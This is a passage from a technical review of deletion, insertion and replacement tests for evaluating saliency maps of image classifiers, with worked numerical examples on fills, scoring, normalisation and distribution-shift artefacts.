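# Deletion and Counterfactual Replacement Tests for Saliency Maps, and the Distribution Shift Each Introduces

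## What the two tests ask of a saliency map

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes in the pixels of an image and returns a score for each category on a fixed list, such as husky, wolf, and school bus. The network computes those scores using millions of learned numbers, and a user can't tell from the scores which parts of the image produced them. A saliency map, or attribution map, is a common attempt to identify those parts. It gives each pixel or region a number meant to show how much it mattered to the classifier's output, and people usually view the map as a heatmap over the image.

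Researchers have no correct answers to compare saliency maps against, so they test the maps by changing the image. In a deletion test, they remove regions in the order the map ranks them, fill each one with something such as black or a blur, and record how far the classifier's score falls. In a replacement test, they replace a highlighted region with the corresponding pixels from a second photograph, the source image, and record the change in score. A weakness of both tests is that the altered images may be unlike anything in the classifier's training data.

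### Which score

For each category the network computes a real number called a logit. A last step, the softmax function, turns the list of logits into probabilities that add up to 1. If z_c is the logit of category c, its probability is

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k),

where the sum runs over all categories. Only the differences between logits affect the result. Suppose the husky logit is 9 and the wolf logit 7, with no other categories; the probability of husky is then about 0.88. Now black out a region and suppose that both logits drop by 3. The probability is still 0.88. A test that records the logit reports an effect of 3, and a test that records the probability reports no effect at all. Probabilities also flatten out near 1. Against a single rival at 0, cutting the husky logit from 9 to 5 only moves the probability from 0.9999 to 0.993.

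This ambiguity also affects the maps. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes a network altered to add the same quantity to every logit, where that quantity depends on a single corner of the last pooling layer. The probabilities and the heatmaps computed from them do not change, but heatmaps computed from logits become badly distorted and tend to look alike whatever the category. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) makes the same point about class activation maps, which can differ drastically even when the classifications are identical. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) counts this in favour of probabilities.

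Researchers differ on whether to score a category by its logit or its probability, and according to *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), attribution methods often leave the choice unclear. Neither score seems right for every purpose. The logit tracks the evidence for husky, while the probability also depends on rival categories, so it can fall because a replaced region looks like a wolf. Readers need to know which score a test recorded. Below, f(x) is the score of one chosen category on image x, and in the worked examples it is a logit.

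### Where maps come from

Most maps come from one of four procedures.

- A gradient map records, for each pixel, how quickly f changes when that pixel changes by a tiny amount.
- A class activation map takes the grids of feature values in a late layer of the network, weights each grid by its importance to the category, and adds them into one coarse heatmap; the popular version, Grad-CAM, gets the weights from gradients.
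- Occlusion slides a patch across the image and records the drop in score at each position.
- Random-mask methods, of which RISE is the best known, hide random parts of the image many times over and give each pixel the average score of the versions in which it stayed visible.

These procedures often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics behind them, cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Someone who wants to rely on a heatmap therefore has to choose among several conflicting ones, and how sensible each one looks is a poor guide.

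### Faithfulness and localisation

Someone judging a map by eye can confuse two properties, faithfulness and localisation. Faithfulness is how well the map reflects what the classifier used. Localisation is how well the map overlaps a region that somebody marked in advance, such as the outline of an object.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) revisits a much-discussed example in which a classifier labels a photograph "husky" because of the snow in the background. A map that outlines the dog would score well on localisation, measured against a box drawn round the dog, but it would be wrong about the classifier. A developer needs the map that highlights the snow, even though it looks wrong and would score poorly. Sarpong and Commey therefore object that localisation measures conflate agreement with human annotation and agreement with the model.

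The temptation to trust a plausible-looking map is stronger in medicine, where clinicians hope to see the heatmap on the tumour. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) point out in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* that a map can overlap a lesion because of the image's structure or the preprocessing, regardless of what evidence the model used. They compared maps for a classifier of breast MRI scans. In the malignant case they display, every category-specific map highlighted the lesion. Yet when they removed patches of the scans in the order given by each map, the area under the curve of the model's confidence (lower is better) ranged from 0.336 for Grad-CAM to 0.447 for the weakest method, compared with 0.512 for a random order. This comparison is loose, because the areas are averaged over all three diagnostic categories and the lesion is visible in only some of the scans. The classifier was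 also right only 57% of the time, but this is a weaker objection than it seems, because a map can faithfully show what a mediocre classifier used.

*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) separates the two properties more cleanly by measuring both on the same photographs. The researchers built a detector of AI-generated images and ran it on 200 photographs in which an AI tool had altered one area. Occlusion maps overlapped the altered area with an average precision of only 0.256, compared with 0.170 for a random map. A plain blob at the centre of the frame, made without using the detector, scored 0.462. The blob overlapped well because edits, especially large ones, tend to cover the middle of a picture. But the occlusion maps did better when the researchers deleted what each map highlighted. Deleting by the occlusion map lowered the detector's logit by 0.176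 more than deleting at random, with a 95% interval from 0.139 to 0.220. For the blob the difference was 0.037, and the interval included zero.

### Reliance as an intervention

The word "used" still needs a definition. Kuturin and colleagues treat a map as a claim about causes, which must be tested by changing the region while holding everything else fixed and seeing whether the score changes. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) traces the idea to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike in every respect but one.

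Write x for the image, S for a region of it, and r for whatever goes into that region instead. Then

effect of S = f(x) − f(x with S set to r).

In a deletion test, r is the fill, which can be black, the mean colour, a blur, noise, or content from a generative model. In a replacement test, r is the matching part of the source image. The rest of the expression is the same, but researchers use it differently in the two tests. In a deletion test, they repeat the subtraction for larger and larger regions and summarise the resulting curve. They first used the replacement test to explain why an image belongs to one category instead of another.

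Covert and colleagues found the same removal step in 26 existing explanation methods, including occlusion and RISE. According to them, three decisions define such a method: how it removes features, which model output it examines, and how it summarises the changes. The tests require the same three decisions, and the first is the difficult one. An ordinary network needs a number at every pixel, so an experimenter can remove a pixel's value only by replacing it with another. Vision transformers are a partial exception. They cut the image into patches, and an experimenter can block chosen patches inside the network's own computation, as Poolpol and colleagues did to get the areas above.

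The causal claim here is about the classifier, because the experimenter intervenes only on the input to a program. A large effect for the snow means that the classifier's husky score depends on those pixels, given r, but it isn't evidence about huskies themselves.

### Three regions, three rankings

A classifier small enough to work out by hand shows how much depends on r. Let the image have three regions, each summarised by a single number, and let the classifier be linear with weights (3, 1, 2):

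f(x) = 3x₁ + 1x₂ + 2x₃.

The image has values (1, 4, 1), so its score is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. Setting region i to r_i changes only one term of the sum, from w_i x_i to w_i r_i, so the effect is

w_i (x_i − r_i).

We try three choices of r. The first is zero everywhere, the usual black fill. The second is the average value of each region over a collection of images, here (0, 3, 0). The third is a single source image with values (1, 2, −1).

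| What goes in | Effect of region 1 | Effect of region 2 | Effect of region 3 | Ranking of regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero fill (0, 0, 0) | 3 × (1 − 0) = 3 | 1 × (4 − 0) = 4 | 2 × (1 − 0) = 2 | 2, 1, 3 |
| Mean fill (0, 3, 0) | 3 × (1 − 0) = 3 | 1 × (4 − 3) = 1 | 2 × (1 − 0) = 2 | 1, 3, 2 |
| Source image (1, 2, −1) | 3 × (1 − 1) = 0 | 1 × (4 − 2) = 2 | 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 | 3, 2, 1 |

Each region comes first once, second once and last once. The model did not change and neither did the image.

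None of the rankings is wrong, because each uses a different comparison. Region 2 ranks first under the zero fill because its value, 4, is far from zero. It ranks last under the mean fill because 4 is close to that region's average of 3. Region 1 has the largest weight in the model but has no effect when the source image is used, because the source image has the same value there. The zero fill measures what each region contributes compared with black, the mean fill compares this image with a typical one, and the source image gives the difference between two particular pictures, so a claim about which region mattered most is incomplete unless it states the comparison.

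Whether a saliency map passes also depends on the choice of r. The gradient of this classifier is (3, 1, 2) for every image, so it ranks the regions 1, 3, 2. Another common map, the gradient multiplied by the pixel values, is (3, 4, 2) for this image and ranks them 2, 1, 3. With a zero fill, the second map passes perfectly and the first fails, but the results reverse with the mean fill because every region of this image is exactly 1 above its mean.

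Picard and colleagues show more generally that, for any linear model and a zero fill, gradient times input gives the best possible deletion order, and that occlusion, RISE and integrated gradients (which averages the gradient along a path from a blank image) match it. They also say that the plain gradient is best when the fill is random noise between 0 and 1 added to the pixels, but this second result has a sign error. Such noise raises a region by ½ on average, so the expected drop in the score is −w_i/2, and disturbing the region with the largest weight raises the score the most. The best deletion order is therefore the reverse of the gradient's order. The ranking under this noise still depends only on the weights, whereas under a zero fill it depends on both the weights and the pixel values, so the choice of fill can change which map scores best even for a linear model.

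Sarpong and Commey conclude that dependence on the reference is correct behaviour, and is a fault only when a researcher doesn't state the reference or presents the result as canonical. That seems right for a single measurement. It is less reassuring when methods are compared, because whoever chooses the fill can determine which method scores best, a risk Picard and colleagues point out.

In the linear model, the effects of separate regions add up, so setting all three regions to zero lowers the score by 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. This additivity does not carry over to real networks. Consider the model f(x) = x₁x₂ at the image (1, 1), an example Sarpong and Commey use for a related purpose. Setting either feature to zero lowers the score from 1 to 0, and so does setting both to zero. Each feature has an effect of 1 when removed alone, but removing the second after the first has no further effect. In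 a network with many such interactions, the effect of removing a region depends on what has already been removed.

### Two senses of "off-distribution"

The linear classifier is also convenient because its formula means the same thing for every input, so its score for (0, 3, −1) is as trustworthy as its score for the original image. Training a neural network, however, constrains its output on images like the training images. For images far from these, called off-distribution images, the network still returns a score, but nothing in training has made that score sensible.

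The term "off-distribution" has two senses that are easy to confuse. In the everyday sense, an image is off-distribution if it looks unnatural to a person, as a photograph with a black square in the middle does. In the other sense, it is off-distribution if it is unfamiliar to the model under test. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) explicitly adopt the second sense in *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*, where an image is in-distribution if it lies near the data the model has learned, even if it looks odd to people.

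An image can look strange to people but be familiar to a network. A network trained on pictures with random black squares cut out of them will handle another black square without trouble. Zhu and colleagues, who fill deleted regions with a generative model, acknowledge that their images may look strange to people after very heavy deletion, yet automatic detectors of unfamiliar inputs still rate them as fairly ordinary. The reverse also happens. An early version of the detector that Kuturin and colleagues built scored 0.9999 at separating real from generated photographs, where 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.7254 when they re-saved the generated photographs in the file format of the real ones, which doesn't change what a picture shows. The detector's training data had included no generated images in that format.

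Only the second sense matters for testing saliency maps, because one of the formula's two terms is f(x with S set to r), the network's score for an altered image. That score depends on how the network responds to an unfamiliar input, not on whether the image looks wrong to a viewer. Suppose that blacking out the snow lowers the husky logit by 4. Some of that drop may come from removing the snow and some from adding a large black shape, and the test does not separate the two. A map could therefore do well on the test by placing deletions where a black shape itself lowers the logit most.

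Picard and colleagues therefore measure an altered image's unfamiliarity by its distance to the nearest known image in the network's internal representation, instead of comparing pixels. Any such measure is a proxy, and it does not address a separate problem, which is that a familiar fill can still count as evidence. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a classifier that tells black cats from white ones. Painting part of a black cat black removes very little evidence and may even raise the score.

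Replacing pixels with ones from a real photograph can still produce an image unlike any in the training data, even though each pixel is ordinary. If the multiplying model's two features are always equal in its training data, then (1, 1) and (0, 0) are both familiar images, but copying the first feature of (0, 0) into (1, 1) gives (0, 1), which does not appear in the training data.

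## The deletion test, step by step

Removing one region and subtracting the classifier's new score from its original score gives the effect of that region alone. A saliency map ranks all the regions, so an experimenter tests the ranking by removing them one after another without putting any back. The procedure needs a classifier, an image, a saliency map and a fill to replace the removed regions.

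1. Run the classifier on the intact image and record the score of one category, usually the one with the highest score.
2. Sort the regions by their values in the map, highest first.
3. Put the fill in place of the top region and record the score again.
4. Do the same with the next region, leaving the earlier ones filled, and carry on until the whole image or a preset share of it has gone.
5. Plot the score against the share removed and reduce the curve to one number, most often the area under it.

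If the classifier depends on the regions the map ranks highest, the score drops sharply early on and the area under the curve is small. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores regions in the same order, so a good map produces an early rise and a large area.

### From pixel flipping to RISE

The test began as pixel flipping on black-and-white images, where removing a pixel meant switching it to the other colour. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended it to colour photographs. They replaced squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random colours, in the order given by a heatmap, and stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image. They used 5,040 photographs from each of three collections and repeated the process ten times to reduce the effect of the random colours.

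Their summary number is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, which is the average drop in score:

AOPC = (1 / (L + 1)) Σ_k [f(x) − f(x_k)], with k running from 0 to L.

Here x_k is the image after k removals and L is the number of removals. A higher AOPC indicates a better map. The researchers called this order "most relevant first" (MoRF) and also ran the test in reverse, "least relevant first" (LeRF), where the score should stay almost unchanged for many removals if the map is good. The area between the two curves is larger when a map correctly ranks both the most and the least relevant parts of the image.

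Samek and colleagues compared three kinds of heatmap. Layer-wise relevance propagation had the highest AOPC on all three collections. It passes the classifier's score back through the network and divides it among the pixels. Gradient maps did worse than a random order on one collection.

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the deletion and insertion scores that later papers usually report. Its deletion test blacks out pixels from most to least salient until the whole image is black, recording the class probability along the way. The score is the area under the probability curve (AUC), and lower is better because removing important pixels should make the probability fall quickly. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores pixels in the same order. It uses blur because a region restored to a plain canvas has a sharp outline, and a classifier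 may mistake an oval piece for a balloon. Petsiuk et al. argue that blur works badly for deletion because a good classifier can guess the contents of a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, RISE maps for a ResNet50 network had a deletion area of 0.108 and an insertion area of 0.727, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. Petsiuk and colleagues call these scores causal and prefer them to human annotation because a map that highlights the road in a photograph of a car can score well if the classifier used the road. This is an advantage over localisation tests. However, the comparison with Grad-CAM is not entirely neutral, because RISE also uses black masks and averages probabilities, so it has the same fill and score as the deletion test.

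### Four regions

This example uses an image with four equal regions. The scores are probabilities, as in RISE. Map A ranks the regions 1, 2, 3, 4, and map B ranks them in the opposite order.

| Share removed | Score following map A | Score following map B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The columns agree at the top and the bottom because the intact image and the completely filled image are the same whatever the order. To get the area, we join the points with straight lines, which gives four trapezoids of width 0.25. The height of each is the mean of two neighbouring scores:

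- Map A: 0.25 × (0.70 + 0.40 + 0.25 + 0.15) = 0.375
- Map B: 0.25 × (0.875 + 0.725 + 0.45 + 0.20) = 0.5625

Map A scores better because the area under its deletion curve is smaller. It also has the higher AOPC. The drops along map A are 0, 0.40, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, which average 0.50. Along map B they are 0, 0.05, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.80, which average 0.35.

Since map B reverses map A, map B's column read from bottom to top is also map A's insertion curve. Restoring region 1 to a filled image gives the same picture as deleting regions 4, 3 and 2 from the original, with a score of 0.30. Map A's insertion area is therefore 0.5625. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) points out this identity, and Wang and Wang (2024), in *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations*, prove in general that inserting the most relevant regions first is equivalent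 to deleting the least relevant first. The identity holds only if both tests use the same fill and record a score at every step. If deletion uses black and insertion uses blur, the two areas are separate measurements. Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2022), in *Poly-CAM*, combine them by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area.

Researchers who test text classifiers use different names. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) defines comprehensiveness as the AOPC when the most relevant words are deleted first, and sufficiency as the AOPC when the least relevant are deleted first. A good map has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. The paper's average also leaves out the intact input, where the drop is always zero, so map A has a comprehensiveness of 2.5/4 = 0.625 and a sufficiency of 1.75/4 = 0.4375. The same curve can therefore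 have an AOPC of 0.50 in one paper and 0.625 in another.

### Settings that change the result

Picard and colleagues found that the choice of fill can change how the maps rank, for both a vision transformer and ResNet50. Other settings matter even when the fill stays fixed.

The experimenter has to choose how much of the image to remove. Samek and colleagues stopped at 15.7%, and *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) mentions studies that stopped at 3.6%, 30% and 50%. Suppose a map C ranks the four regions 2, 4, 1, 3 and produces the scores 0.90, 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.10. Its area is 0.3375, so it beats map A over the full run. But an experimenter who stops after one region would choose map A, which has lowered the score to 0.50, compared with 0.60 for map C. A short test checks only the top of the ranking, which may be reasonable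 because that is what people notice in a heatmap.

Step size matters less in this example, but removing two regions at a time changes the areas for maps A and B to 0.40 and 0.55 and shrinks the gap from 0.19 to 0.15. The number of steps also affects AOPC. In the experiments in *Convolutional Neural Network Interpretability with General Pattern Theory* (2021), AOPC rose for the first 10 to 20 removals and then dipped. The dip means that some late removals raised the category's score. Each term in AOPC measures the drop from the intact image, so removing an irrelevant pixel leaves the drop unchanged, and the average can fall only if the score has climbed back up. The paper's explanation, that unimportant pixels come later and their small effects dilute the average, therefore can't be right as it stands.

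The size of the pieces has a larger effect. Wang and Wang blacked out randomly chosen squares, from single pixels up to 32 by 32. For the same share of the image removed, smaller pieces lowered the probability faster. The squares were chosen without a map, so the difference had to come from how the deletions damaged the image. They therefore recommend patches, although these make the map coarser.

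According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion favours maps that sharply highlight a few places, while insertion favours more spread-out maps, which bring in secondary evidence sooner. Making the paper's own maps finer improved the deletion area from 0.097 to 0.090 but worsened the insertion area from 0.402 to 0.340.

They prefer deletion because it starts from the real image and stays close to it at first. Wang and Wang prefer the least-relevant-first order, which amounts to insertion. They argue that almost any damage to an image lowers the score, so an order that aims for a low score can succeed by doing damage. Wang and Wang seem to have the better argument when the test runs to the end, since both curves then cover the full range from nothing removed to everything removed. But in a short test, the images stay closer to the original under deletion.

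The choice between logits and probabilities affects which ranking comes out best, as well as the size of the effects. Wang and Wang searched for the best ranking under each measure, and each ranking beat the other on the measure it was optimised for.

Researchers normalise the curves in different ways. Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, divide each curve by its maximum, which would change map A's area from 0.375 to 0.417. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), on models that handle both images and text, rescales each curve to run from 1 to 0, which would change the area to 0.344. It also replaces each score with the lowest so far, so the curve never rises. If the scores are 0.90, 0.30, 0.60, 0.20 and 0.10, the rise from 0.30 to 0.60 shows that the second region counted against the category, but the adjusted curve is flat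 there.

Normalising matters most for comparisons between classifiers. Edin and colleagues illustrate this with two linear models of four features, all equal to 1. One has weights (0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4) and the other (0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2). The correct attributions in a linear model are the weights times the inputs, so both models can have perfect maps. But the perfect map has a comprehensiveness of 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, because the second model depends mainly on one feature.

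In real text classifiers the highest possible AOPC averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another on the same data. An AOPC of 0.25 would be excellent for the former and poor for the latter. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies in leading venues that compared models in this way. They rescale the score between the lowest and highest AOPC that any ordering can reach for that model and input:

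normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

Finding those limits exactly means trying all N! orderings of N features, so for longer texts a search approximates the limits by keeping only the most promising partial orderings.

### What a ranking leaves out

Step 2 turns the saliency map's values into an ordering, and the later steps use only that ordering. Gomez and colleagues showed this by rescaling one saliency map in several ways that preserved the order of its values. Some versions highlighted much of the image and others only a small spot, but all had the same deletion and insertion scores.

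In the four-region example, a map with values (0.28, 0.26, 0.24, 0.22) and one with values (0.97, 0.015, 0.010, 0.005) both count as map A because they rank the regions in the same order. A viewer would conclude from the first that the regions mattered about equally, and from the second that only region 1 mattered. Both conclusions would be wrong, because the actual drops were 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10.

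Gomez and colleagues propose correlating the map's values with the drop at each step, a measure they call Deletion Correlation. On a bird-recognition network, it was 0.57 for RISE and between 0.31 and 0.36 for the other methods tested on it. The matching measure for insertion was slightly negative for all of these methods. Gomez and colleagues caution that none of the methods was designed to produce accurate values.

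Deletion Correlation also can't test whether the ratios between a map's saliency values are right, which is how Gomez and colleagues define a well-calibrated map, because a correlation does not change when a constant is added to every value. It is 0.91 and 0.95 for the two maps above, although the near-uniform map makes region 1 only 1.3 times as important as region 4 and the sharp map makes it 194 times as important. The drops for those two regions differ by a factor of 4.

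An ordering also can't express how regions work together. Edin and colleagues give two small models that show the problem. In the first, regions back each other up:

f(x) = 0.7 (x₁ or x₂) + 0.3 (x₃ or x₄).

Each x is 1 if the region is present and 0 if it is removed. For example, x₁ and x₂ could be two huskies in the same photograph, either of which is enough for the classifier. The score falls only when both are removed, so the best deletion order is 1, 2, 3, 4, which removes them together at the start. In the insertion test, restoring the second husky adds nothing once the first is back, so the best order starts with one region from each pair, such as 1, 3, 2, 4. No single map can therefore give the best score on both tests, even for a classifier this simple.

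In the other model, regions matter only together:

f(x) = 0.7 (x₁ and x₂) + 0.3 (x₃ and x₄).

Regions 1 and 2 are equally necessary. Removing either lowers the output by 0.7 and, as in the multiplying model x₁x₂, removing the other afterwards doesn't lower it further. The best deletion order is therefore 1, 3, 2, 4, which takes one region from each pair first. Its comprehensiveness is (0.7 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.925. A map should rank regions 1 and 2 at the top if they matter equally and more than the rest, but a map that does so gets a lower score, (0.7 + 0.7 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.85.

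Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, state the condition under which one ranking suffices: the best set of n regions to keep must always be part of the best set of n + 1. This condition fails easily. Suppose region 3 alone scores 0.4, while regions 1 and 2 score 0.9 together but 0 separately. Region 3 is the best single region to keep, but it isn't in the best pair. Møller and colleagues admit that the condition is unrealistic for many models, but reply that anyone who draws a single heatmap has already assumed it. That is a fair reply to other makers of heatmaps, though it doesn't help someone who wants to know what the classifier used.

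### Maps made to win the test

If the deletion score measures faithfulness, the most faithful map is the one with the best possible score. The score depends only on the order in which a map ranks the patches, so Wang and Wang search for the best-scoring ordering. An image cut into 49 patches has about 6 × 10⁶² orderings, and the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. They start from one ordering and repeatedly swap two patches, keeping every swap that improves the score and occasionally one that doesn't.

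To find out how close their ordering comes to the optimum, they used a grid of only 16 patches. For each number of deletions, they tried every possible set of patches and kept the best, without requiring that each set contain the one before. No ordering can do better than these sets, and the difference between them and their ordering was almost invisible.

On a ResNet-18 network, Wang and Wang's explanation produced a summed gap of 32 to 34 between the least-relevant-first and most-relevant-first curves, depending on the fill. Grad-CAM, the best of eight existing methods on that network, reached only 16 to 17. Wang and Wang call their result the principled explanation for the deletion test, but they question whether it is the explanation anyone wants.

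Their own heatmaps give reason for doubt. With 16 patches, the ordering optimised to lower the score picks out meaningful parts of a photograph of a crane. With smaller patches, the maps turn into noise, even though the search optimises the same score. The classifier's evidence for "crane" presumably stays in the same places however finely the picture is divided, so the smaller patches probably just give the search more ways to confuse the network.

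Two groups have since trained networks to produce high-scoring maps in a single pass, which avoids a long search for each image. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) replace the sorting step with a smooth approximation so they can train a map-making network on the deletion and insertion scores themselves. They expected a network trained on individual pixels to exploit fine artefacts that the classifier is vulnerable to, so they rank whole cells of a grid, change the grid's size and position during training, and penalise isolated bright spots.

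On a vision transformer and 50,000 ImageNet photographs, their maps had a deletion area of 0.138 and an insertion area of 0.611. The strongest competitor, a method that removes sets of patches from the transformer's input, had 0.142 and 0.638. After three further training steps on each test image, the new maps led on both measures, with 0.122 and 0.649. The competitor still did slightly better on another test, in which the researchers dimmed each image in proportion to the map's values and measured the drop in confidence, which averaged 11.2% for the competitor and 12.5% for the new maps. Schinagl and colleagues describe deletion and insertion as proxies with known shortcomings.

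Møller and colleagues train their network by choosing a number k at random, keeping the k top-ranked pixels and rewarding a high score for what is left. They vary the fill during training so that the network can't specialise in one. Averaged over four classifiers, insertion minus deletion was 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE, although RISE scored 0.139 higher on one of the four, an older network called VGG16. The new maps also did well on a related test, which measures how much of the image must be deleted before the predicted category changes. For ResNet50, this was 17% with the new maps and 24% with RISE. This is only weak support for the method, because the second test also deletes pixels in the order of the map. They also scrambled the classifier's weights and found that the maps changed. This is more useful evidence, because it suggests that the map-making network hasn't simply learned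 to outline objects.

It is still unclear whether a map that wins is more faithful. If importance means the effect of deletion, then it is more faithful by definition, because the best deletion order is the correct ranking. Wang and Wang come close to defining importance this way. But people usually want to know what the classifier relied on to classify the intact image. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) checked whether the test measures this by optimising maps for the insertion score. These maps got the highest scores on every network they tried, but they were fragmented and noisy, and the same procedure could make the networks predict the target category from an all-black image.

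They then identified the channels (grids of feature values) in a late layer of the networks that supported the original prediction. To do this, they repeatedly switched off the most important remaining channel until the probability had fallen by at least half. When they repeated the insertion test with those channels switched off, the optimised maps kept about 80% of their insertion score. The channels that accounted for at least half of the probability on the real photograph therefore accounted for only about a fifth of the score on the partial images. This means the pixels highlighted in the optimised maps produced the right answer mostly through other channels.

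Removing half of an image inevitably changes some of the network's internal values, but it is harder to excuse a score that survives without those channels. Zhang and McMillan reduced the problem by blocking any optimisation step that would push an internal value further from its value on the original image. The strictest version of this rule preserved the original computation best, while a looser version kept more of the insertion score. They conclude that control over the output is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. For maps trained on the score, that seems right to me only if "necessary" is read loosely, because a correct map is penalised in the example above of a model with paired regions.

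Englebert and colleagues call visual inspection of the maps the gold standard and warn that these scores should never replace it. But judging maps by eye brings back the confusion between faithfulness and localisation. In their example, a classifier trained to find fractures in X-rays appeared to rely on the plaster cast, and someone judging by eye could easily have preferred a map that highlighted the bone.

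*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) describes the general danger as Goodhart's law, by which a score that was valid for one set of methods can stop being valid once people design new methods to raise it. People can also raise the score by changing the classifier. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) dramatically raised the comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores of text classifiers without changing their predictions or explanations on ordinary texts. They could do so because a text with its important words removed is unlike ordinary text, so a classifier's response to one can be changed without changing its response to the other.

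## Why deletion produces unfamiliar images, and how the fill decides the ranking

In a deletion test, blacking out the snow may lower the husky score because the snow is gone or because the classifier has met an unfamiliar picture. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, repeat an objection that the test leaves these two explanations mixed together. For any set of removed pixels, we can write

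fall in score = evidence lost + artefact,

where the artefact is the part of the fall that comes from the unfamiliarity of the altered picture. The experimenter observes only the sum.

The artefact can distort a comparison of maps when it depends on which pixels are removed as well as how many. If it depended only on how many, it would do little harm, because it would be the same for every map at each step. Suppose one map highlights a compact region, and removing the tenth of the image it ranks highest lowers the logit by 3 through lost evidence and by 1 through the artefact. Another map highlights scattered pixels, and removing its top tenth lowers the logit by only 1 through lost evidence but by 4 through the artefact, because the image becomes speckled. The total fall is 4 for the compact map and 5 for the scattered map, so the scattered map ranks higher even though the pixels it highlights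 hold a third as much evidence.

*Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks* (2022) tries to put an upper bound on the artefact. Removing the least important pixels first destroys little evidence, so most of the resulting fall in probability should be artefact. For a given share of pixels removed, the paper uses the smallest such fall among its maps as the bound. The bound would be exact if the artefact depended only on the share removed, but it doesn't, so the paper adds a correction. Wang and Wang found that small black squares lower the probability faster than large ones covering the same area, so the correction matters a good deal.

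Comparing a map with a random order doesn't solve the problem either. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) includes a random order among six saliency methods to expose the flaw, and identifies isolated pixels as a cause. A random order scatters its deletions and isolates the remaining pixels. This may produce a larger artefact than a compact map does, so a good map could score worse than the random order.

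### Where the artefact comes from

The colour of the fill is one source of error. Filling a black cat's fur with black barely changes the image, so a map that correctly ranks the fur first gets a flat deletion curve. Sturmfels and colleagues describe the same problem in integrated gradients, which multiplies each pixel's importance by its difference from a reference image. With a black reference, the map leaves out the black parts of a killer whale. In their medical example, a reference value of zero would give no importance to a blood sugar level of zero, even though a patient with that level would be dying.

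Llorente, Boal and Sánchez-Úbeda (2023), in *A matter of attitude*, predict the effect of deleting a pixel from the direction in which its colour changes. Where the gradient is positive, brightening a pixel raises the score and blacking it out lowers it. Where the gradient is negative, turning the pixel white lowers the score. They recorded how often a ResNet-18 trained on small photographs kept its original prediction as they deleted pixels. For black deletion, ranking pixels by their positive gradients alone cut the area under the curve from 0.23 to 0.11, compared with the usual map, which ignores the sign. For white deletion, ranking by negative gradients alone cut it from 0.22 to 0.12. The ranking that works better therefore depends on the fill colour. The pixel's original brightness also matters, because blacking out a bright pixel changes it more than blacking out a dim one.

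The edges of replaced regions also make images unfamiliar. Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) point out in *EvalAttAI* that replaced pixels create sharp contrasts that the network never learned to process. RISE softens its masks for this reason, and *Smooth-edged Perturbations Improve Perturbation-based Image Explanations* (2024) extends the idea to other methods by altering pixels more strongly near the centre of a segment than at its border. However, soft edges only partly remove the pixels near the border, which makes it less clear what the test has deleted.

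The shape of the deleted region can also count as evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues worried about ovals that look like balloons, and a grid of black squares slightly resembles a crossword. Shape can also preserve evidence for the original class. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) compared square pieces with pieces cut along the outlines of objects. With simple fills, the classifier kept more of its original confidence when the pieces followed the outlines. They attribute this to the outline leaking information, since a bird-shaped patch of grey still has the silhouette of a bird.

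The effect of lost context is harder to classify as evidence or artefact. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) removed the people from 21,634 photographs and checked whether a network still listed the same other objects. A ResNet-50's list changed more often than a vision transformer's. Some of those changes may be legitimate, because a person standing on the water is real evidence for a surfboard. The experiment measures the effect of losing that evidence together with the artefact caused by the black patch where the person stood.

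Even a fill with no visible seams can leave an artefact. In the pixel-flipping experiment in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a simple algorithm filled in the removed pixels to avoid visible flaws. Integrated gradients still produced by far the steepest initial fall in the network's score, which would normally count in a map's favour, but the fall then stalled. The review links this to adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that fool a network, and notes that occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation were not affected.

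### Missingness bias

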